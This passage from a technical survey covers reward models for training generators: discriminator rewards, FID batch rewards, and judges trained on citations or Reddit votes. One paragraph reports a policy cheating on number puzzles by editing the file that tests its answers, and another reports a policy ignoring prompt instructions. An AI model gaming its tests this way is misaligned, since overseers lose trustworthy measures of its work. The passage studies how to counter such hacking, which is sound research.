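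To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. The best achievable gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies √(log M) by only 1.4. For their smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M fitted badly.

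In the proof, the limit depends on the number of different answers in the comparisons, which is at most 2M for M pairs. If an editor makes ten thousand pairs out of two hundred stories, the number that counts is two hundred. If all of the stories are relevant to the prompt, the limit is 3.3 standard deviations, compared with 4.5 for ten thousand pairs in which no story appears twice. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the model assumes that rating one story reveals nothing about another, whereas a real reward model can generalise from features the stories share. The experiments also selected among the base model's outputs instead of training a policy, and they used no human preferences.

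All three studies use a single standard of quality as the truth. More comparisons bring the reward model closer to that standard but don't reduce any gap between the standard and a particular editor's preferences. If the standard is the average of raters A and B, even a perfect reward model gives the medium version the highest score.

### What general scores are good for

A general score works on prompts that the editor's ratings never covered. If she has rated only stories about families and the sea, a reward fitted to her ratings may be useless for a story about a bank robbery, but a general score can still detect confused sentences and a plot that makes no sense. It can also help at the start of training, when no rollout yet beats a story she loved, by separating better attempts from worse ones. In the watercolour run trained on HPSv3 without a judge, most of the improvement came from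 bad paintings becoming rare.

Hong and colleagues' results for two sizes of Janus-Pro suggest that this help can run out. The overall score in the table combines GPT-4o's ratings of how well an image matches its prompt (70%), how realistic it is (20%) and how attractive it looks (10%).

| Model | Matches prompt | Realism | Looks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, before | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 | 0.278 |
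| After training on HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 | 0.359 |
| 7 billion parameters, before | 0.434 | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.469 |
| After training on HPSv2 | 0.416 | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.451 |

The smaller model improved on everything. The larger one started out better, and training made its images more attractive but less realistic and less faithful to the prompt. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. A policy that still makes crude mistakes can easily raise its score by fixing them. Once those mistakes are gone, shortcuts may be the easiest remaining way to raise the score.

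An editor could therefore use a general score as a minimum standard. Every story above some threshold would get the same marks for general quality, and her own reward would rank them. The policy would then gain nothing from extra polish above the threshold. It could still use a shortcut to get a bad story over the threshold, so she would need to read some of the stories that just pass.

### Telling the score whose taste to follow

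A developer can avoid averaging by giving the reward model a second input that identifies the rater:

r(y, u) = g(y) + u · f(y)

Here y is the output, g is the part of the score that all raters share, f measures a feature on which they differ, and u is how much a rater likes that feature. For the bold, medium and plain versions, let g be the average marks of 5.5, 6 and 5.5, and let f be 4.5, 0 and −4.5. With u = 1 the formula gives A's marks of 10, 6 and 1, and with u = −1 it gives B's marks of 1, 6 and 10. If the policy also receives u, it can learn to write boldly for A and plainly for B.

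This could make good use of a few ratings, because the developer learns g and f from many people and a new editor's ratings only have to determine u. A few comparisons between bold and plain stories might be enough. With twenty such features there would be twenty numbers to estimate, far fewer than the parameters of a reward model.

However, a model can learn how rater A differs from rater B only if its training data includes pairs on which they chose differently, and a filter that keeps only near-unanimous pairs removes those. Developers who want to condition on the rater should keep every vote and a record of who cast it.

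A stated style, such as "plain prose, few adjectives", could replace the rater's identity. An editor who can describe what she wants would then need no ratings. But the training data would need pairs where which text is better depends on the stated style. If the same text is better under every style, the reward model can ignore the description and score general quality.

*HPSv3++* uses a similar mechanism for a different purpose. Its reward model adjusts the score using two extra inputs, which describe how capable the image generator is and how far its training has progressed. Neither input describes who is judging. Accuracy on a set of human comparisons rose from 76.5% to 86.7% in the training stage that added these inputs, but that stage also included other new training, which may account for some of the gain.

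Conditioning also can't represent a taste for something that the earlier raters didn't care about. If none of them responded to whether an ending was earned, f probably doesn't measure it, and no value of u will make the score reflect an editor's love of earned endings. Shortcuts can also survive conditioning. If the shared part g rewards length, every editor gets longer stories, whatever her u is.

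## Rewards for being indistinguishable from a set of examples

The editor could train a second model, the discriminator, to tell the policy's stories from the loved ones, instead of comparing each new story with the loved ones. The discriminator reads a story y and returns D(y), the probability that y came from the "love" pile and not from the policy. The policy's reward is D(y), so the reward is higher for stories that the discriminator classifies as loved ones.

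Training repeats three steps:

1. The policy writes a batch of stories.
2. The training program mixes them with loved stories and updates the discriminator to label both kinds correctly.
3. The discriminator scores the policy's stories, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more probable.

As the policy improves, the discriminator has to detect subtler differences between the policy's outputs and the examples. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced this method in 2014 to train image generators, and called it generative adversarial networks. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon used it to train a policy from an expert's behaviour, and called their version generative adversarial imitation learning. Cai and colleagues and others have since adapted the method to language models.

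### The target is a distribution

The discriminator's training maximises

E[log D(y)] over the examples + E[log(1 − D(y))] over the policy's outputs

Let p_E(y) be the probability of story y under the distribution the examples come from, and p_π(y) its probability under the policy. Story y then contributes p_E log D + p_π log(1 − D). This is largest where its derivative is zero, so p_E/D = p_π/(1 − D), and the optimal discriminator is

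D*(y) = p_E(y) / (p_E(y) + p_π(y))

Suppose again that good writers answer the lighthouse prompt with five kinds of story equally often, while the policy writes ghost stories 60% of the time and each of the other kinds 10% of the time. A ghost story earns 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25 and a comedy earns 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.67, so the policy shifts toward comedies even if its ghost stories are just as good. A bland blend of all five kinds, which did best when the reward was closeness to one unknown reference, now earns nothing because no good writer produces it. Once the policy writes each kind 20% of the time, every story earns 0.5 and the updates stop.

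This only works if the discriminator keeps learning. Against one that had stopped, the best policy would write no ghost stories at all. With a discriminator that is always optimal, the policy's average reward is

Σ p_π(y) · p_E(y) / (p_π(y) + p_E(y))

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) shows that maximising this sum minimises a standard measure of the distance between the two distributions. The sum reaches its maximum of 0.5 only when the distributions match. The policy above averages 0.42, and one that wrote only ghost stories would average 0.17. So a policy can't score well by perfecting one loved story or one kind of story.

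### How few examples bring copying back

The discriminator is trained on a finite sample of what good writers produce, not the full distribution. If the sample is a hundred loved stories, it gives each of them a probability of 1% and every other story a probability of zero. A discriminator powerful enough to memorise the sample can therefore give D = 0 to any new story, however good. Only the hundred stories then pass, and the optimal policy reproduces them in equal proportions.

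Copying the examples is optimal here, but as with exact matching, a policy is more likely to fail to learn, because nearly every rollout would score close to zero. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) reports a similar result for adversarial networks, using artificial data so that the training set could be any size. Smaller sets gave worse results and outputs that were farther from the training examples. The paper suggests that the discriminator memorised the examples, easily rejected everything else, and so gave the generator less useful feedback.

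The developer can prevent memorising by restricting the discriminator's input. Damani and colleagues train theirs on features of the output instead of the full text. For stories, a language model first writes a short description of plot, style and tone, and the discriminator receives only that description. Many different stories fit a description like "melancholy, first person, slow", so a new story can pass without repeating an old one. But if the descriptions include plots and there are only a hundred of them, the discriminator could memorise the plots, and the policy would be rewarded for reusing them as templates.

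### Learning the author instead of the quality

The discriminator's labels record who wrote each text. If the loved stories use British spelling and the policy uses American spelling, the discriminator can separate the two groups perfectly without learning anything about good writing. Once the policy switches to British spelling, the discriminator can then use another easy difference, perhaps paragraph length. In theory, the policy eventually has to remove every difference, including those in quality, but a real training run may spend all its time on the easy ones.

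When Damani and colleagues gave a discriminator the full text of stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories alternated between long and short as each model adapted to the other. In another experiment, they trained a policy to repair faulty programs with a discriminator as the only reward. The policy learned to make small edits, as the human programmers had, but didn't repair more programs. The discriminator could read an edit's size directly from the text, but it would have had to infer whether the program now ran correctly.

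Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the labels to counter this. (Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour.) Their examples are traces, which are written-out solutions to questions in mathematics, medicine and other fields. The discriminator learns to separate two mixed groups:

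- good traces, which are the expert's, plus those from the policy that reach the same answer as the expert;
- bad traces, which are those from the policy that reach a different answer, plus expert traces with deliberate errors.

In school mathematics, the program corrupts an expert trace by flipping a plus or minus sign, changing a number, or swapping the final answer with an earlier result. For the other subjects, a language model uses the expert's format to write a plausible argument for each wrong option. A corrupted trace keeps the expert's style but loses the quality, so the discriminator can't reject it on style. The policy's correct traces have the quality but not the expert's style.

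Fanconi and colleagues tested the parts separately on a model with 3 billion parameters. The last column shows how often the reward ranks a correct trace above an incorrect one.

| Labels | Policy's accuracy | Correct trace ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 31% | 62% |
| With answer agreement | 56% | 77% |
| With corrupted traces as well | 56–58% | 78–85% |

Answer agreement produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy. The corrupted traces mainly made the reward a better measure of correctness. With both changes, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54, while its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

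In the main experiments, a version that scores only the end of each trace beat fine-tuning on the expert traces in seven of nine combinations of model and subject. With this version, Qwen2.5-7B solved 85.8% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning and 89.0% with a reward for correct answers. A version that scored every token reached only 38.4%, so the method can be unstable. Comparing a policy's answer with the expert's comes close to checking whether the answer is correct, although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier.

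The editor has no answers to compare. She could rate some of the policy's own stories and add the ones she loves to the examples, so that the policy's style appears among both the positives and the negatives. She could also corrupt loved stories, for instance by replacing an earned ending with one the story hasn't set up. But she would have to know what makes the stories good to remove it, and the discriminator would learn to detect only the kinds of damage she thought of. Her "okay" pile is an easier source of negatives, if it comes from the same sort of writers as the loved stories.

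### A critic that compares two answers

A discriminator that sees one output at a time also has to guess more often as the policy approaches the expert, which makes the policy's reward noisy. Cai and colleagues therefore designed RARO (Relativistic Adversarial Reasoning Optimization), in which the discriminator, called a critic, sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question. The critic reasons in writing, then picks the answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. It earns 1 if it picks correctly, the policy earns 1 if the critic picks wrongly, and each earns a partial reward for a tie.

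One language model acts as both the policy and the critic. The critic also trains on answers from earlier in the run, so that it doesn't forget how to spot old mistakes. It sees only the answers, not the policy's reasoning. In mathematics, where answers are short, this leaves few clues about who wrote each one, and the most useful clue is that one of them is wrong.

The table compares RARO with fine-tuning on the same expert answers and, where possible, with a reward from a program that checks answers.

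| Task | Fine-tuning | RARO | Answer checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown puzzles, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters: rating out of 100 | 65.4 | 77.3 | – |
| Poetry, 7 billion parameters: wins against the expert's poem | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 41.3% to 36.9% when the critic saw one answer at a time, and to 38.6% without ties. Removing the old answers lowered accuracy the most, to 35.4%, about the same as fine-tuning.

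The critic evidently learned something about correctness, because the small model's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6% when the critic picked the best of 16 answers in a knockout tournament. The poetry results are harder to interpret, because style is part of a poem and gives the critic many more clues to who wrote it. GPT-5 judged the poems on literary quality and on how well they followed the prompt, and it may share some of the critic's preferences.

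### Combining the discriminator with a check

Damani and colleagues use a discriminator for what a check leaves out. Their reward is

R(y) = C(y) · D(y)

where C(y) is 1 if the output passes the check and 0 otherwise. An output that fails earns nothing however human it looks, and among those that pass, the more human ones earn more.

In the program-repair experiment, the check was a set of tests. Training on the tests alone made the policy rewrite whole programs, despite instructions in the prompt not to. With the combined reward, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, close to the result with tests alone, and the edits stayed about as small as human edits.

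For stories, the examples were 25,000 highly rated replies to writing prompts on Reddit, and the check was whether a judge preferred the new story to a human one. According to a different judge, GPT-5.5, the share of wins against human stories rose from 2% to 22%. A policy trained only to win did slightly better, but 30% of its stories were overwritten and more than half had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. The discriminator corrected this because a tone five times as common in the policy's stories as in human ones is an easy clue. At those frequencies, D* for an ominous story would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17.

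A third experiment used number puzzles in which the policy could cheat by editing the file that tests its answer. When Damani and colleagues trained on the tests with a penalty for departing from the fine-tuned model, the policy cheated more than 96% of the time at every strength of penalty they tried. A cheating answer shares most of its tokens with an honest one, so it incurs little penalty. With the discriminator, cheating started to spread around step 30, then fell back to about 1%, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. A tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating, so a policy that matched them exactly would have cheated more often than this one.

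Multiplying C and D mattered here because adding them would still give a cheating answer 1 for passing the test, even after the discriminator had detected it.

### Reference images as positives

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 in *The Image as Its Own Reward*. Their method, Adv-GRPO, treats reference images as positive examples and the generator's images as negative ones. In one version, the discriminator starts as PickScore, a model trained on human preferences. Adv-GRPO retrains it only when generated images score higher on average than the references, which suggests that the generator is exploiting the score. In human comparisons of image quality, this version beat a generator trained on a fixed PickScore 70% of the time, though the two had almost the same PickScore.

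The other version uses DINOv2, a general vision network. The network stays fixed and only a small classifier on top of it is trained, which limits how much the discriminator can memorise. Twelve raters preferred images from the generator trained this way to those from the untrained generator 72.4% of the time on aesthetics. It also beat a generator that Mao and colleagues trained to maximise DINO similarity to the references, in 75.2% of comparisons on aesthetics and 66.3% on quality. This is fairly direct evidence that being indistinguishable from the set of references is a better training goal than being close to one of them.

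When the references were anime or science-fiction pictures, the generator took on those styles. The method also seemed to need few references, since DINO similarity rose from 0.592 before training to 0.621 with 200 references and 0.619 with 1,000. But copying the references would also raise that score. Another generator, Qwen-Image, made the references for the main experiments, so the discriminator may partly have learned to recognise features typical of Qwen-Image's pictures.

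### Scoring a batch instead of one output

A discriminator's reward reflects variety only through what it has learned about the policy's habits. A developer can also measure variety directly by scoring a whole batch. For images, the usual measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features that a vision network called Inception finds in generated and real images. A simplified form is

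FID = ‖μ_E − μ_π‖² + ‖σ_E − σ_π‖²

where μ is the mean of each feature, σ is its standard deviation, and lower is better. Suppose brightness is the only feature, and the examples have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2. If every generated image has a brightness of 5, each one is perfectly typical, but the batch has no spread and its FID is 0 + 2² = 4.

To calculate rewards for GRPO, *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps a set of 5,000 generated images, replaces 50 of them with new ones, and recalculates the FID. All 50 new images share one reward, which is higher when the FID is lower. Training with this reward reduced the image generator's FID from 8.30 to 5.77. When the generator was trained on a score for single images instead, the FID rose to 34.26, variety collapsed and strange rainbow patterns appeared. The comparison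 is uneven because only the first run was trained on FID, but a similar distance based on DINOv2 features also fell in that run, from 230 to 165. However, the gains were negligible when the generator used the faster sampling method that is normal after training.

Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026), in *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, give each image its own reward:

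r(image) = FID without the image − FID with it

If a batch has brightnesses of 5, 5, 5 and 7, its FID is 1.54. Removing the 7 would raise the FID to 4, so that image gets a reward of 2.46, while each 5 gets 0.03. In a batch of 7, 7, 7 and 5, each 7 gets −0.64. The same image gets a higher reward when the policy rarely makes anything like it. FIDgrad, a reward in *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026), has the same property and uses a derivative to estimate each image's effect.

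A simpler way to encourage variety is to give each image a bonus for differing from the rest of its group. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) warns that noisy or poor images can earn a large bonus, which is close to what Kant called mannerism. A batch reward instead sets a target for the spread, so an image with a brightness of 50 would make the FID much worse.

Batch rewards don't guarantee variety in practice. Baran and colleagues combined their batch reward with two scores for single images and trained generators of three sizes. FID improved for all three, but the smallest generator's recall, which measures how much of the range of real images it covers, fell from 0.61 to 0.54. FID also depends on the features it uses, and *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) cites evidence that Inception features agree poorly with human judgements of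 modern generators. The editor would need features for stories, and a hundred loved stories are enough to estimate the averages of a few features but not of thousands.

### The ceiling

Once a policy matches the examples, the optimal discriminator gives every output 0.5, so all advantages are zero and this reward can't improve the policy further. If the policy then writes a story that is better than any of the examples but unlike them, the discriminator can tell it apart from them, and the reward falls. A policy that matched the examples perfectly would win about half of its comparisons with them. RARO's poems won 25% and the stories won 22%, so these methods could still have improved by imitation alone.

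The policy also has to match the weaker examples. Suppose the editor adores a fifth of her loved stories and merely likes the others. A policy that wrote only the kind she adores would get an average reward of 0.2/(0.2 + 1) = 0.17, compared with 0.5 for one that reproduced the whole mixture. She can raise the limit on quality by keeping only the stories she adores as examples, but a smaller set is easier for the discriminator to memorise. To get stories better than the examples, she needs a second source of reward, such as a judge that compares new stories with the loved stories.

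## Judges trained on comparisons and how far their judgement transfers

The watercolour project used a general vision model as its judge and never trained it on the author's ratings. A developer can instead train the judge on pairs of works in which people preferred one to the other, then use it to reward a policy. This works only if the judge's choices still match people's preferences on works unlike its training pairs, including those the policy produces.

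### What a comparison shows

The editor's "love" rating for Marta's story applies to the whole story, so it doesn't show what the editor loved in it. A comparison narrows this down, because only a difference between two stories can explain why the editor prefers one of them.

Suppose a reward model scores a story by adding up features such as its length and its ending, each multiplied by a weight:

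r(y) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(y)

When story a beats story b, training with the Bradley–Terry formula changes each weight by

Δwₖ ∝ (1 − P(a beats b)) · (fₖ(a) − fₖ(b))

If the two stories are equally long, the second factor is zero for length, so the weight on length doesn't change. Developers therefore match pairs on features they don't want the judge to learn from.

They can also balance a feature, so that the longer story wins half the time. Balancing does more than matching if the judge starts with a bias. Suppose it gives the longer story an 80% chance of winning. A win for the longer story then raises the weight on length by 0.2, and a win for the shorter one lowers it by 0.8, so a balanced set of pairs steadily removes the bias. Pairs of equal length would leave the bias in place, and it would reappear when the judge compared stories of different lengths.

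The drawback of matching is that the judge can't learn that a matched feature matters. If the endings in every pair the editor compares are both earned or both unearned, her choices can't teach the judge that she cares about endings.

### Citations as votes

Tong and colleagues built a set of matched pairs from 2.1 million scientific preprints published through 2024. They paired papers from the same subfield with similar dates, and kept a pair only if one paper had at least eight more citations than the other and the gap was at least 30% of the higher count. This gave 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics.

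The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out some reasoning, and predicts which has more citations. Tong and colleagues trained it with GRPO, using eight attempts per pair and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The judge could learn in the same way that models learn mathematics because its predictions can be checked against citation counts, whereas a request to "propose a good research idea" has no checkable answer.

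In testing, an answer counts as correct only if the judge picks the right paper in both orders of presentation. A judge that tossed a coin each time would score 25%, one that always picked the first paper would score 0%, and one that guessed but kept the same guess when the order was switched would score 50%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%, and much of that gain probably came from no longer choosing by position.

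The results for the larger model, Qwen3-30B, are easier to interpret:

| Test | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| New papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention scores | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

On the first test, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without any of this training. The trained judge scored 1.1 percentage points higher, which is within sampling error. GPT-5.4 did better on computer science (87.5% against 83.5%) but worse on mathematics and physics. Training on comparisons therefore brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a much stronger general one, but not clearly beyond it. Tong and colleagues compare their judge with the strong general models only on this test, so it isn't known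 which would do better on the others.

### How far the scientific judge transfers

The result for 2025 papers is good evidence that the judge didn't just memorise which papers became famous. On 194 pairs of papers published after the release of Qwen3-30B, which can't have been in the base model's training data, accuracy still rose from 69.6% to 81.4%.

To test transfer between fields, Tong and colleagues trained separate judges on computer science alone. For Qwen3-30B, this raised accuracy on physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the judge trained on all fields, so well under half of the gain carried over. But for Qwen2.5-32B, the judge trained only on computer science scored 79.1% on physics, nearly the same as the 79.4% for the judge trained on all fields. Transfer from computer science to physics seems to depend heavily on the base model. The 5.6-point gain on biology is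 weaker evidence than either physics result, because it amounts to only nine of 160 pairs.

The peer-review test used easy pairs, which weakens what looks like the most impressive transfer, given that reviewing a paper is different from citing it. Tong and colleagues took submissions to a machine-learning conference, dropped the half on which reviewers disagreed most, and then kept only those in the top and bottom tenth by rating. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. The test shows that the judge can tell papers reviewers liked from papers they disliked, but most decisions about taste concern works much closer together.

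### Visibility and merit

Citations measure visibility as well as merit. Researchers may cite a paper because its author is famous, because its topic is fashionable or because many others cite it. A judge trained on citations could therefore learn to recognise papers that many people will see.

The judge never sees authors' names, and matching by subfield removes some differences in how fashionable the topics are. Tong and colleagues also tested the judge on two more tightly matched sets of pairs. In 541 pairs, both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same subfield and quarter. In another 245, an embedding model rated the papers' topics as similar. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets, so an author's fame and the broad topic can't explain the whole gain. However, one of an author's papers can still be more visible than another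 for reasons unrelated to its quality.

The success with online attention scores doesn't help answer this objection. Those scores count mentions in places such as news, social media and policy documents, so a judge that had learned only to predict visibility would also do well on them. The peer-review scores are better evidence because reviewers at least try to assess the work.

Another problem is that the formal definition of impact adds up citations over all future years, but Tong and colleagues counted the citations of the 2025 papers in July 2026, when even the oldest were about a year and a half old. As they acknowledge, work that the field takes ten years to appreciate would count as the loser in a comparison. A policy trained on such a judge could easily learn to prefer ideas that other researchers will pick up quickly.

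### A tournament among the model's own ideas

To train a model to propose ideas, Tong and colleagues gave it 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025, one at a time, and asked for a follow-up idea in the form of a title and abstract. For each paper the model wrote eight ideas, and the 4-billion-parameter version of the judge compared every idea with every other. As in the image training by Wang and colleagues, the reward for idea i is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

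rᵢ = (1/(G − 1)) · Σⱼ s(i, j)

The sum runs over the other ideas in the group, G is the group's size, and s(i, j) is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 otherwise. With eight ideas there are 28 comparisons.

Each of the policy's attempts competes against its other attempts, so the competition gets harder as the policy improves. A win rate against a fixed pool stops rising once the policy beats everything in the pool. The rated papers are not in the tournament, so an idea isn't rewarded for resembling one of them. The citation data affect the policy only through the judge's choices.

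But a tournament doesn't measure absolute quality. Each comparison produces exactly one win, so the average reward is always 0.5, and the training curve can't show whether the ideas are improving. If the judge ranks consistently, the eight ideas always win 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 comparisons. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the best idea always gets an advantage of +1.5, whether it is excellent or only slightly better than seven poor ones. The eight ideas also can't all tie, because each would need three and a half wins, so every group changes the policy.

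The tournament also sets no limit on how far a trait the judge favours can grow. If the judge slightly favours abstracts that make grand claims, the abstract with the grandest claims in each group wins, and the policy that writes the next group makes grander claims.

After training, the 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of the untrained model 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time for seed papers published after the training period. When Tong and colleagues used the untrained version of the judge for the reward instead, the win rates were 73.0% and 70.5%. Training the judge on citations helped, but most of the improvement over 50% came without it.

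GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro judged these ideas by majority vote, with no human expert involved. They used the same criterion as the judge in training, which was which idea would get more citations. Together the three models pick the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, which reasonably qualifies them to judge papers. Unlike the abstract of a real paper, the abstract of an idea can promise anything, because nobody has carried out the idea and there are no findings it has to fit. A policy could therefore raise its win rate by writing more promising abstracts without having better ideas, and this evaluation might not detect it.

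Tong and colleagues also compared the trained model's ideas with those of the three strong models. Its average win rate against them rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after, though it still lost to Gemini 3 Pro more often than it won. All three models were also on the panel, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

### Stories and upvotes

For stories, reader votes can take the place of citations. For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) collected stories from a Reddit forum where many people write in response to the same prompt and readers vote on the stories. They trained judges on 43,827 pairs from before 2023 and tested the judges on 2,480 later pairs.

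The researchers corrected for two irrelevant advantages. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, so they kept only pairs in which the story with more votes was posted later. A judge that could see the posting times would then get every pair right, but the text doesn't contain them. Longer stories also won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until shorter and longer stories won equally often.

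To see whether this selection mattered, Fein and colleagues trained small judges on less carefully selected pairs. With 395,000 pairs not matched by time, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With more than a million pairs matched by time but not balanced for length, it levelled off at 70%, and the judge preferred the longer story in most pairs. Both did worse than a judge trained on the 43,827 selected pairs. The test pairs were also balanced for length, so a bias toward length was bound to lower accuracy, but an editor would want that kind of test.

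The best judges agreed with the votes on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested. One of the trained judges was then tested on new stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt, and 46 people compared the two. They preferred the story the judge had picked as best 57% of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on these stories.

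The best and worst of 64 stories should be the easiest pair for a good judge to get right, so 57% is disappointing. The two percentages aren't quite comparable, though, because a Reddit score combines the votes of many readers, while the 57% is based on the choices of individuals, who disagree with one another. If each of eleven people independently had a 58% chance of choosing the judge's favourite, the majority would choose it about 70% of the time. Stories by the same two models may also differ less in quality than stories by thousands of people. Still, the test on model-written stories is much closer to what the judge would have to do in reinforcement learning, and accuracy on old pairs greatly overestimated how well it would do.

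The judge has also learned what Reddit users like. Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, so an editor who dislikes punchlines would often disagree with this judge.

### Judges that explain their verdicts

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) built a judge for storytelling that writes out its reasons before choosing, rather than simply returning a score. Professional screenwriters had compared more than 4,000 pairs of stories without giving reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the reasons by analysing each pair twice, once in each order, covering aspects such as plot and character. Li and colleagues kept the roughly 1,400 analyses that reached the screenwriter's verdict both times and fine-tuned the judge on them. They then used GRPO to reward it for correct verdicts on the remaining pairs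 and on extra pairs where several strong models agreed.

*LitBench* and *Rewarding Creativity* reached opposite conclusions about whether the reasoning helps:

| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes | Agreement with screenwriters |
|---|---|---|
| Best general model | 73% | 62.0% |
| Trained to give a score | 78% | 54.1% |
| Trained to reason first | 72% | 68.3% |

One possible explanation is that written reasoning helps a judge only when training rewards the verdict it leads to. In *LitBench*, the reasoning judge only imitated explanations written by GPT-4.1. A judge trained this way can learn to sound like a critic without its verdicts improving. The judge that Li and colleagues trained was also rewarded for its verdicts, which raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 68.3%. The scientific judge learned in the same way.

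However, the scoring judge's 54.1% is suspicious. On 500 test pairs, that is hardly distinguishable from chance, while the same kind of model reached 78% on Reddit stories. The judge may have had too few pairs to learn from, or something may have gone wrong in its training. It is also unclear how far the training reflects the screenwriters' taste, because an appendix describes the training preferences as machine annotations, while the main text gives the screenwriters a much larger role.

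Li and colleagues had people judge the final stories on 300 new prompts. These annotators preferred the trained writer's stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 59.1% of the time and preferred Gemini's 25.4% of the time, with the rest tied. They also compared two policies that were trained the same way except for the judge, and preferred the one trained with the reasoning judge 62.7% of the time. These human judgements are better evidence than a panel of language models could give, although the other judge was right only 54.1% of the time and so was easy to beat.

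To assign rewards, the training program picks one story at random from each group as a reference. Every other story gets +1 if the judge prefers it to the reference and −1 otherwise. For eight stories, this takes seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair, but it gives the policy less information. If the judge ranks consistently, the reference is the best or worst story in a quarter of groups, and the other seven stories then get identical rewards.

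### Two ways to get a reward from the same model

A judge's form can affect what it learns even when the training pairs are the same. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two common forms. An explicit reward model turns the prompt x and the output y into a hidden representation h, a long list of numbers inside the language model, and multiplies it by a list of learned weights u:

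r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

An implicit reward model uses the probabilities that the language model gives to the output:

r(x, y) = β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))

This is the formula for the optimal policy, rearranged to give the reward. Direct Preference Optimization uses it to train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

Suppose a model is trained on a single comparison, in which "Yes" beats "No". Before training, it gives "Yes" and "No" a probability of 30% each, and "Sure" and "Nope" 20% each. Training raises the internal score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No", which changes their probabilities to roughly 83% and 1.5%. "Sure" and "Nope" both fall to 7.5%, because the four probabilities must add up to 100%. The implicit reward is now much higher for "Yes" than for "No", but it is the same for "Sure" and "Nope". An explicit reward model could rank "Sure" above "Nope", because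 the language model probably represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes".

Razin and colleagues prove this for one-word answers when training leaves the hidden representations fixed. An implicit model then scores 50% on pairs of unseen words however long it trains. For an explicit model, one comparison changes the reward of a new output by an amount proportional to

h(new output) · (h(winner) − h(loser))

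so the reward rises if the new output resembles the winner more than the loser in the model's representation. In longer answers, an implicit model can even learn the wrong order, because raising the probability of one wording lowers the probability of others that would fit in the same place.

One test used answers that agreed or disagreed with a statement, then paraphrases of those answers. Explicit and implicit models were both perfect on the original wording. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. In a more realistic test with chatbot answers, explicit models also did better on paraphrases and on translations into French and Spanish. But when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or code, implicit models did as well or better. Reading the reward from the hidden representation,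 as explicit models do, protects against changes of wording but apparently not against changes of subject.

Razin and colleagues showed that implicit models can learn to judge answers without learning to write them. They used a puzzle about finding a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The implicit models told correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit models, but could not produce a single correct route. This ruled out the explanation that implicit models judge worse because they also have to learn to write good answers.

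### When the raters change

A judge can also fail on a new dataset because different people made the comparisons, under different instructions. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one set of preferences for helpful answers and tested them on two others, and did the same for harmless answers. The datasets in each category are meant to measure the same quality, but their prompts, writing styles and raters differ.

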